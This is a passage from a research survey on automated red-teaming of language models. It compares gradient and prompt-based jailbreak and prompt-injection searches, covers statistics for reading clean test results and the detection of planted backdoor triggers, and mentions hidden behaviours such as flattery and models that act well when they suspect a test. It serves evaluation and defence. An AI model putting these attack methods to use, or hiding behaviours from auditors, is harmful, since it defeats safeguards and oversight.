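The result also depends on the attacker model. With the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker, TAP's success rate when searching for one injection for many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's. With a separate search for each task, it fell only to 36.6%, still well ahead of GCG's. TAP seems to have beaten GCG when the attacker model was capable enough, and finding one injection for many tasks seems to be harder than finding one for each.

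*Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers) tested three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, giving each 500 iterations on 18 behaviours. AttnGCG, a variant of GCG that also optimizes for the model's attention to the suffix, succeeded on one behaviour. PAPILLON, which uses a language model to write and revise prompts for each behaviour, succeeded on four. GPTFuzzer, which uses a language model to alter a pool of existing jailbreak templates, succeeded on 15.

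An iteration meant something different for each method, though. In each iteration, GPTFuzzer tested a new template on all 18 behaviours, so it had 500 chances to elicit a harmful answer for each behaviour. AttnGCG used its 500 steps to reduce the loss and then submitted one suffix per behaviour. GPTFuzzer also started with 25 human-written jailbreak templates, while PAPILLON started with none. The gap between their results suggests that much of GPTFuzzer's success came from those starting templates.

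The ten-step test by Ehghaghi and colleagues did count FLOPs, and GCG needed about 17 times as many as randomly chosen templates to reach 50% success. These results all favor trying readable prompts first, especially when effective templates already exist. They are weaker evidence about the value of gradients, because the competing methods started from human knowledge of jailbreaks or used a model that had learned it. A tester could also start GCG from a good template.

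### Claudini's test at fixed FLOPs

*Claudini* provides the strongest evidence for using gradients. It tested 33 existing methods with the same number of FLOPs each and used AI agents to try to design better ones.

In the main test, each method had to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, using a 15-token suffix and no other text. Random strings have no meaning to exploit, so this tests the search more than the attacker's knowledge of jailbreaks. The compute limit was 10¹⁷ FLOPs, enough for about 290,000 loss evaluations of 25 tokens each on a 7-billion-parameter model. That is close to one standard GCG run.

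An agent, usually running Claude Opus 4.6, could read the code and results of all the existing methods. It wrote a new algorithm, tested it within the FLOP limit, looked at the result and tried again, about 100 times. The table shows the mean loss on new random strings for some of the methods:

| Search method | Average | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
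| GCG | 4.43 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 1.78 | 5.04 | 7.62 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 1.68 | 3.55 | 5.32 |
| ADC (relaxation) | 4.47 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 0.27 | 4.25 | 8.62 |
| Agent-designed relaxation (v82) | 1.85 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 2.33 | 0.27 |
| Genetic search by Lapid and colleagues | 10.51 | 8.66 | 8.43 | 9.97 | 14.76 | 10.76 |
| RAILS | 13.01 | 11.11 | 10.52 | 13.34 | 17.37 | 12.71 |

GCG came eighth of the 33 existing methods. The highest-ranked method that *Claudini* classes as gradient-free, the genetic search, came 22nd. The random local search by Andriushchenko and colleagues came 27th, RAILS 28th and an adapted version of Best-of-N sampling 30th. On each of the five models, plain GCG had a much lower loss than any of these four.

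The losses are probably averages per token, because a uniform guess over 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5 per token, or 115 for a string of ten. If so, RAILS did no better than uniform guessing, and even GCG was far from forcing the whole string. The test then shows that gradient methods progress much faster on a very hard problem, but not that they would produce more failures on an easier one.

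Using gradients did not guarantee good results. Seven gradient-based methods, including GBDA and PEZ, ranked below the genetic search. AutoPrompt's average loss was 9.24, more than twice GCG's, which fits the earlier finding that testing one position at a time makes poor use of the same gradients.

The adaptations also removed much of what makes some attacks effective. *Claudini* dropped the handwritten template and specially chosen starting suffixes from the search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, and turned Best-of-N into a local search that keeps a change only if it lowers the loss. The study warns that a method ranked low here may still be a strong jailbreak.

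### What the agents added

The agent-designed methods also did well on practical attacks. In the earlier test against the safety filter GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, each method had 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The best existing attack, a GCG variant called I-GCG, had a 47.5% success rate. The best methods from the agents' two separate runs reached 80% and 75%, and both use gradients. *Claudini* reports the most successful of the 100 versions from each run, so selection may account for part of the lead, though I-GCG was also the best of 33 existing attacks.

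For prompt injection, the researchers tested algorithms that agents had developed on random strings against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The v82 algorithm succeeded on 100% of the 50 test examples, compared with 82% for the best existing method, even after tuning. The agents had never worked with that model or that task.

The agents mostly combined parts of published methods. The new ideas were mainly ways to escape local optima, such as changing a few tokens at random when progress stalls and then resuming the search. One of the two best methods against the safety filter does this, so it combines gradient and random search.

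However, the FLOP limit covers only the final attack. If all 100 experiments in the random-string run used their full budget on each of five training strings, development took 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 500 times the budget of one attack, not counting the agents' own computation. That much compute is reasonable for a method that many testers will reuse, but someone who needs to test one model once should include it in the total.

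### Why the results disagree

Tuning explains some of the difference between methods, but not the gap between gradient and gradient-free search. *Claudini* used Optuna, an automatic tuning program, to try 100 sets of settings for each of the 25 methods with the lowest losses. This lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, about the same as the best untuned method. RAILS and two of the other gradient-free methods were not in the top 25, so they were not tuned. But RAILS's untuned loss was more than eight points higher than GCG's, and in the published results tuning lowered no method's average loss by as much as two points.

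Tuning a method on one model can also make it perform worse on others. Optuna tuned every method on Qwen-2.5-7B, where ADC's loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24. On Llama-2-7B, the same settings raised ADC's loss from 6.63 to 10.89. Similarly, the agent-designed v82 did far better than tuned GCG on Qwen but worse than untuned GCG on Llama-2, even though v82 was developed partly on Llama-2.

The difficulty of the target string is a more likely explanation. Pandya and colleagues wanted a single word that the injected text already asked for, and Nurlanov and colleagues wanted an agreeable opening, which chat models often write. Many different suffixes probably make such strings more likely, so 512 random replacements will often include a good one. A model would almost never write a string of ten random tokens, and useful replacements for that target are probably rare. This would explain why random candidates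 did about as well as gradient-chosen ones on the easier targets but much worse on the random string.

Researchers could test this explanation by running GCG once with gradient-chosen candidates and once with random ones, on strings that range from easy to hard. *Claudini*'s 33 methods don't include GCG with random candidates. RAILS is the nearest substitute, but it also differs from GCG in its loss and in the number of candidates per step.

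The choice of loss also matters. Pandya and colleagues suspect that gradients of the usual token-forcing loss carry little useful information. Their attack, ASTRA, first minimises a loss that measures how much of the model's attention goes to anything other than the injected instruction, then switches to ordinary GCG. With 25 free tokens against models defended by SecAlign, which uses similar training to Meta-SecAlign, ASTRA succeeded on 57.5% of examples on Llama-3-8B, compared with 32.5% for GCG. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 77.5% and 57.5%. This suggests that GCG's weak results against SecAlign were partly due to its loss. A search with random candidates could also minimise the new loss, so the comparison isn't direct evidence that gradients help.

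The target string and the position of the optimized tokens can matter as much as how the search picks candidates. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG succeeded in about 13% of attempts when the target was a plain sentence agreeing to the attacker's instruction, and 5% when it was the exact code of the tool call. Putting 15 tokens on each side of the instruction gave about 14% success, compared with 3% when all 30 came after it. Researchers who choose these settings badly could easily blame gradients for a low success rate.

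Random starts add a lot of noise. When Pandya and colleagues used few runs per example, the difference in loss between the gradient and random versions had a standard deviation of 8.4 across examples. On any single example, either version could do much better by luck. Comparisons with one run per behaviour therefore need many behaviours, and repeating each search from several starts is safer.

GCG is a poor proxy for gradient methods in general. Xu and colleagues report success on 54% of requests for GCG on Llama-2-7B and 100% for both I-GCG and TAO-Attack. Part of the improvement comes from changes to the target strings or the loss, which a gradient-free search could also use. *Claudini* removed TAO-Attack's loss and kept only its rule for choosing candidates, and the average loss was still 3.26, compared with 4.43 for GCG. So a better rule for choosing candidates from the same gradient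 does help, at least on random strings.

The evidence suggests that plain GCG has little or no advantage over random candidates when it is easy to force the model to produce the target string, and that good gradient methods have a large advantage when it is hard. The gradient adds less than 1% to the FLOPs of a step, so a tester with the weights can use it with little extra compute. Repeating the run with random candidates would show whether the gradient helps on a particular target.

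### Targets without public weights

A tester without the target's weights has to rely on suffixes that transfer from open models. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on several requests and open models at once, adding a new request whenever the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. In 2023, the resulting suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of requests to Claude.

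Transfer to newer models has been much weaker. Hofer and colleagues took injections that GCG had found on Qwen3-4B, keeping only cases with some success there, and tried them on seven other models. On Qwen3-32B, injections optimized for one task succeeded in 25% of attempts, and those optimized across tasks succeeded in 36%. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the injections succeeded in less than 2% of attempts. The highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

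In the main test, TAP queried GPT-5 directly, and its injections meant to work across tasks succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for the transferred GCG injections. Despite this low rate, TAP succeeded at least once in four runs on 30% of the combinations of user task and attack.

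## When enumeration or random sampling finds no failure, what has been shown?

When a search finds no failure, the conclusion it supports depends on how the search chose its inputs. Suppose a tester tries every one-token ending on one request at temperature 0, and every answer is harmless. Then no one-token ending causes a failure on that request under that setup. The result gives no information about two-token endings or other requests.

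Suppose the tester instead draws 500 prompts at random from a log of real requests, and all 500 answers are harmless. The tester can then estimate an upper limit on how often the target fails across the whole log, including on prompts nobody tried. But the result doesn't show that any particular untried prompt is safe.

A benchmark can be treated as an enumeration or as a sample. A model that refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has passed a complete enumeration of that list. To estimate the model's failure rate on harmful requests in general, the tester has to assume that the 520 behave like random draws from a larger population, although nobody drew them that way. The calculations below that use 520 prompts all depend on this assumption.

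### The zero-failure bound

If each draw has probability p of producing a failure, n independent draws all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 clean draws, the bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 draws. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 3/n is a good approximation, known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 medical paper titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

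The bound means that if the failure rate were higher than 0.57%, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. This is different from saying that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%.

Finding no failures in a small sample puts only a weak upper bound on the failure rate. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a check of 20 components found no false signals from an AI evaluation. The study reports this as an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of false signals, not as a rate of zero.

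A tester can also start from the failure rate the test should rule out. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, the test needs 299 trials if the true rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

Tests often use far fewer draws than the target will face in use. A target that fails 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 draws, but a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 uses to at most 5%, the failure rate must be below about 0.005%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low takes about 58,000 draws without a failure.

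These bounds cover only the failures the judge catches. The best judge in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues missed 18% of real failures. If a judge misses that share at random, the bound from 520 clean verdicts rises from 0.57% to 0.70%.

### When an enumeration stops early

Suppose a tester plans to try all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary, but the budget runs out after 10,000 with no failures. If the tester shuffled the list first, the 10,000 are a random sample from it. If K tokens in the list cause a failure, each has a 90% chance of being untested, so the chance of missing all K is about 0.9ᴷ. This is 5.2% for K = 28 and 4.7% for K = 29, so at 95% confidence at most 28 failing tokens remain.

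The rule of three would have given 30. The difference matters more as the search nears the end of the list, because each test removes a token from the untested set. After 50,000 clean tests, at most 4 failing tokens remain, whereas the rule of three gives 6. Ruling out a single failing token at 95% confidence takes 95,000 tests.

If the tester tries tokens in list order, finding no failures in the first 10,000 does not limit how many of the remaining 90,000 could fail. Many vocabularies list common fragments first, and under-trained tokens tend to be rare, so the first 10,000 may well be the safest part of the list. Shuffling the list first uses no queries, so there is little reason not to do it.

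A grid of request types needs more care if the answers are random. In the earlier grid of 1,000 cells, 59 draws per cell gave a 95% chance of seeing a failure in any given cell with a 5% failure rate. If no cell shows a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that every cell's rate is below 5%, because even one worse cell would probably have shown a failure.

If some cells do fail, though, the tester can't apply the same bound to each of the clean ones. In a grid where every cell fails 5% of the time, about 48 cells would come out clean by chance. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a corrected bound of log(M/α)/n, where M is the number of categories, n is the number of draws per cell and α is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 cells and α = 5%, the bound is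 about 9.9/n, so lowering it to 5% takes about 200 draws per cell. Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only the clean cells in M makes the bound unreliable, because the results then determine which cells are counted.

### How much should a clean result change belief?

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, argues that people both overrate and underrate clean benchmark results. The formulas are simple, and recalculating the main figures with them gives the same values.

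The method compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the target fails at rate p, and under the second it fails half as often, since safety reports most commonly claim a 50% improvement. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The new odds on the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. With 520 clean trials and p = 1%, Λ is 0.073, so the odds shrink by a factor of about 14. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so the odds fall by only 23%.

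Any number of clean trials gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Kaur sets out how many it takes to support stronger claims:

| Claim after a clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds on the higher rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A target failing at rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
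| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The factor a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds start even, the developer should want a factor of 100. A tester who can run at most 100,000 trials cannot reach even a factor of 2 when the rate in question is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for such rare failures developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

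The number of clean trials needed depends heavily on which hypotheses are compared. It takes 595 clean trials to shift the odds by a factor of 20 toward a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate. If the alternative to the 1% rate is a model that never fails, 299 are enough. Someone who only wants to know whether the rate is as high as 1% therefore needs about half as many trials.

Kaur also calculates when observing one failure is stronger evidence than observing none. With 520 trials, the two results shift the odds by the same factor at p = 0.133%, and one failure is stronger evidence at lower values of p. At p = 0.01%, observing one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while observing none lowers them by less than 3%.

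When p is above 0.133%, finding no failures in 520 trials is stronger evidence than finding one. Above about 0.27%, however, a single failure also favours the lower rate. At p = 1%, for example, the higher rate predicts about five failures, so finding one shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 7, and finding none shifts them by a factor of 14. A result of no failures therefore outweighs a single failure that favours the higher rate only when p is between 0.133% and about 0.27%. One reproduced failure also shows that the model can produce the output at all, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

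### Prompts from the same template

All these figures assume independent trials. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt from a template tends to refuse the others. If each template has m prompts, and results within a template have correlation ρ, the standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. This raises the zero-failure bound from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is a rough shortcut and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies between templates. With the same m and ρ, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. If all the prompts from a template always pass or fail together, the benchmark amounts to 21 trials and the bound is about 13%.

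The tester can't estimate ρ from a run without failures, because such a run doesn't show whether failures come in groups. They have to assume a value instead, or estimate it from a similar model that does fail.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a failure rate per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but the rate per answer can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. If none had been bad, treating the answers as independent would have given an upper bound of 0.18% on the failure rate, compared with 0.91% for 328 independent prompts.

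### Test prompts and real use

A sample directly bounds the failure rate only for the distribution it came from. If no request is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test distribution, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. If the test distribution leaves out some requests that occur in real use, this multiplication gives no bound, and the target could fail on every one of them.

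Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 with one another but about 0.06 with the real queries. The collection consists mostly of ordinary queries, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

A developer with access to real traffic can reduce this gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5-series models will misbehave after release. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. These came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data and were filtered further, so the measured rates best represent that part of the traffic.

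Even a perfect sample of past traffic has limited value against an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a million causes a failure, ordinary users will rarely send it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Long tests usually find some failures. After fixing them, the developer wants to know how likely a new kind is. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of failure types that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If 1,000 draws reveal 12 types of failure, five of which appeared once, the next draw has an estimated 0.5% chance of revealing a new type.

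This works because, if one of the 1,000 draws is removed at random, its type is missing from the other 999 only if that type appeared once, which is true of five draws.

If the test found no failures, this estimate is an uninformative zero. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this problem in fuzzing, where a program feeds generated inputs to software to find bugs. It counts bugs and also other behaviours that inputs trigger, such as the paths they take through the code. A new bug is one kind of new behaviour, so the chance of finding a new bug can't exceed the chance of seeing any new behaviour.

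Language models have no obvious counterpart to a path through code. A tester could count topics, groups of similar answers or, with full access to the model, combinations of internal features. But the bound works only if every new kind of failure also counts as a new behaviour. A model can give a harmful answer on a familiar topic in a familiar style, and a tester who counts only topics would miss it.

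With random fuzzing, the estimate is often far too high, because a single input can reach many new parts of the code. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the first input reaches 23 blocks of code, which makes the estimated "probability" 23. The paper's alternative counts the inputs that reached something seen only once, so the result can't exceed 1. On eight real programs, its median error was about a fifth of the older estimate's.

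Another problem is that a developer who checks the estimate repeatedly and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough may stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid no matter when the developer stops.

The method works like a gambler betting that the chance of a draw revealing a new failure type is below some value u. The gambler starts with $1. Each draw multiplies the money by 1 + λu if it reveals no new failure type and by 1 − λ(1 − u) if it does, where λ is the size of the bet. If the true chance is u or more, the bets don't favour the gambler, so the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below u.

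With u = 1% and the largest possible bet, 302 draws without a new failure type are enough, only three more than the 299 needed when the sample size is fixed in advance. But one new failure type would lose 99% of the money. The full method therefore averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that a run of early discoveries loses less of it.

Li and colleagues tested this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 types of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 randomly drawn sessions to show that the next one had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new type. If all 3,045 had been free of failures, the zero-failure bound would have been about 0.1%. The 10% bound was much weaker because new types kept appearing.

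The method also treats all new failures as equally serious. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### Bias under adaptive search

Good–Turing assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption by saving inputs that reach new code and building later inputs from them, much as an evolutionary search does. A bug that was nearly impossible to reach at first can then become easy to find.

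In 2018, Böhme ran AFL, an adaptive fuzzer, on six programs and found that estimators designed for random fuzzing still worked fairly well. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that these estimators substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns. Reaching the intended level of risk might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer than an engineer who trusts them would expect.

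Lee and Böhme later tested three estimators meant for adaptive fuzzing. One underestimated by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs, and typically by a factor of about 2,600. The other two, including their own, typically overestimated by factors of about 70 and 33. Overestimates waste testing time, but underestimates can lead a developer to release unsafe software.

Li and colleagues allow the tester to change the mix of tasks during a test, provided the tester knows how much more or less likely each task is in the test than in real use. Testers usually can't calculate that ratio for a search that rewrites its most successful prompts, so for language models it is safer to base these estimates on a separate set of random draws.

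### Verifying a region instead of a list

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. Current methods don't scale to a full-size language model, so *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applied verification to the last layer of guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful text. They trained three toxic-text classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

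They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and recorded the numbers that reach its last layer. They then drew a box around the results by setting a minimum and a maximum for each number, after rotating the axes to make the box fit more tightly. The last layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so the lowest score in the box is at a corner. That corner combines the minimum of every number with a positive weight and the maximum of every number with a negative weight. If its score is above the blocking threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box.

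No box passed, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. But each classifier scored some of the original toxic texts far below its threshold, as low as 0.002. A box that contains a known miss can't pass, so ordinary testing on the same 10,000 texts would already have shown that the classifiers could fail.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated what share of the fitted probability each classifier would block. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but BERT then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

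If a box did pass, the proof would cover infinitely many points, but it might still leave out most toxic text. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the toxic texts held out for testing. The proof also starts at the last layer, so it doesn't show which texts produce points inside the box. Other kinds of harm, such as privacy violations, would need their own boxes.

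## When an optimized search finds no failure, what has been shown?

A standard GCG run that finds no failure doesn't estimate the failure rate of any population of inputs, even though it measures the loss of about 250,000 of them. Each step's 512 candidates are variations on the best one from the step before, so the inputs don't come from a fixed distribution, and a different random start would lead to a different 250,000. If they were independent random draws, a run without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1 in 83,000, by the rule of three.

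The number of evaluations can also make a search look weaker than it is, because it measures computation rather than the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example of a suffix with five critical positions, local search needed about 5,700 tries to achieve what random sampling would need 10 billion tries to achieve.

Kaur proposes counting the campaign, one complete run from a fresh start, as the trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each written in response to the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different seed or operator and carry nothing over. Kaur expects that the most common way to misuse these statistics in an evaluator's favour will be to count the prompts inside a campaign as separate trials.

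### Weighing a failed campaign

Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds on a model that has the failure in question, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds on an acceptable model. As with random prompts, a null result multiplies the odds that the model has the failure by a likelihood ratio, here (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur expresses it in bits:

evidence per campaign = |log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))|

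Each bit of evidence from a clean result halves the odds of the failure. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which corresponds to 3.17 bits. A tester who began with even odds would now put the probability of the failure at 10%. With random prompts, the tester would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

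If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, which gives 0.58 bits of evidence. A prior probability of 50% would fall to 40%. Five such campaigns provide 2.92 bits, still less than one campaign of the first kind. An attack success rate measured on vulnerable models gives only q₁, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

Adding up bits in this way assumes that the campaigns miss independently. Suppose q₁ is 0.9 because every campaign has a 10% chance of missing through bad luck. All five campaigns would then miss only once in 100,000 times. But q₁ could also be 0.9 because the search always finds nine out of ten kinds of failure and never finds the tenth. All five campaigns would then miss one time in ten, and the last four would add no evidence.

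Real searches seem to fall between fully independent and fully correlated. In the agent tests by Hofer and colleagues, gradient search succeeded in about 25% of attempts. If the runs had been independent and the tasks equally hard, four runs would have succeeded at least once on 68% of tasks, but the actual figure was 50%. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would be an extreme case of correlation, because every campaign would fail for the same reason.

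### Measuring q₁ with planted failures

A tester can't determine q₁ from a failed search alone. To measure it, the tester must run the same search many times on a positive control, which is a model known to have the failure. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them.

Researchers usually make a control by training a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger and to behave normally otherwise. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the trigger-finding contest that Andriushchenko and colleagues won with local search. The organisers planted a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama-2-7B. Twelve teams submitted strings of 5 to 15 tokens, and a separate model scored how harmful the strings made the answers to 2,300 hidden questions.

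A submission counts as a success here if it closed at least half the gap between the score with no trigger and the score with the planted trigger. Seven of the 12 teams succeeded on each of two models, six on a third, five on a fourth and two on the fifth. The organisers had planted all five triggers in the same way, so q₁ can vary a lot even among similar failures.

The contest was also easier than testing a real model. The two best teams narrowed their search by comparing the five models with one another, and a tester rarely has related models to compare. The organisers also poisoned 25% of the training data, although 5% is enough to plant a working trigger.

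Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measured both rates. Their scanner uses models' tendency to memorize the examples that planted the trigger. It samples text from the model at 510 decoding settings, collects recurring strings and scores them on signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable output. It then tests the ten highest-scoring candidates.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to print a fixed sentence (q₁ ≈ 0.88) and flagged none of 13 clean ones (q₀ = 0). If these rates are exact, a null result provides 3.0 bits of evidence. But with so few models, q₁ could be as low as 0.76 and q₀ as high as 0.21, at 95% confidence for each. At both limits, a null result provides only 1.7 bits. All 41 models had the same trigger, so the scanner's detection rate for other triggers could be quite different.

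Two rival scanners did worse on these models than their original papers reported. One of them, BAIT, detected 43% to 92% of the poisoned models, depending on the model family. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a larger test of BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them poisoned. A test of that size can give more precise estimates of the detection and false-positive rates, but the results still depend on how the testers planted the triggers.

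Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured q₁ for whole campaigns. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent carried out 16 separate investigations of each model with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the behaviour in each investigation.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It averaged 51.3% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. If q₀ is zero and the campaigns are independent, cutting the odds that a model has the behaviour tenfold would take four failed campaigns at the first rate and ten at the second.

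These averages obscure behaviours that an agent rarely finds. An agent that could only chat with one model identified its hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. When the agent could also use a tool that wrote varied prompts and supplied the opening words of the model's answers, it succeeded in 15 of 16. A failed run with chat alone therefore provided only about 0.09 bits of evidence that the bias was absent.

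### When the search also succeeds on acceptable models

A high q₀ is a problem in trigger searches because a search can find a string that works without finding the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) planted triggers in roughly 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and trained matching clean models. It tested three gradient-guided methods, including GCG with five free tokens and up to 300 steps. None recovered a planted trigger. The searches ended up with generic suffixes that jailbroke the model without the trigger.

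Both q₁ and q₀ depend on whether such a suffix counts as a success. If any harmful answer counts, q₁ may be high, but q₀ may be nearly as high because the same kind of suffix could work on a clean model. If only finding the planted trigger counts, q₁ was zero in these tests.

Plain enumeration did better. Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger on about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Because the researchers had put the trigger in the list, this shows how often it stood out from other tokens, not how often a tester would have thought to try it.

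On some models, the trigger could hardly stand out because random tokens often caused the failure too. On one model, 97% of the random tokens did so. On another, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. A second test, which measures how a token affects the link between the model's weights and its refusals, reduced the number of false hits. It removed most of the ordinary jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers, so it lowered q₀ while barely reducing q₁.

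In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a search on poisoned models found mostly garbled strings with little or no relation to the planted triggers. On 712 harmful questions, the strings' average success rate was less than 5% below that of the planted triggers. A tester would have to run the same search on clean copies of the models to find out how many of these successes depended on the poisoning.

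The false-alarm rate also depends on which clean models are tested. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a detector raised no false alarms on clean models trained with one set of settings, but flagged two of six clean models in a test that varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. If a tester knows only an upper limit on q₀, using that limit in the formula gives the minimum evidence a null result provides.

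### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones because the planting leaves traces. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues looks for memorized training examples, and the best teams in the 2024 contest looked for tokens that training had changed. A jailbreak that nobody planted leaves neither trace. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the trained behaviour easier to detect than behaviour that emerged more diffusely.

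A method that finds one kind of planted trigger can miss another. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that misbehaved when a prompt expressed obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the planted behaviour, so the scanner would have had little relevant memorized text to use.

In other ways, planted failures may be harder to find. A planted trigger is often one specific phrase, while thousands of different suffixes may exploit a natural weakness. Gradient search missed every trigger in *ToxScreen* but still found jailbreaks. For one model in the 2024 contest, two submissions scored as more harmful than the planted trigger. (The contest report gives the number as one in its text but lists two in its results.) The winning team's string for that model shared no tokens with the trigger.

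Inputs other than the exact trigger can sometimes activate a planted behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that single tokens from a five-token trigger activated it in their smallest model about half the time. In *ToxScreen*, a model trained to respond to phrases about one US president also responded to the names of two others.

The success rate on planted triggers is therefore most useful for judging whether someone has planted a similar trigger, and is weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general. Hughes, Xing and colleagues doubt that their own triggers are the most dangerous kind. They expect those to depend on the model's awareness of its situation, which a search over short strings may never reproduce.

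### How a search misses failures that exist

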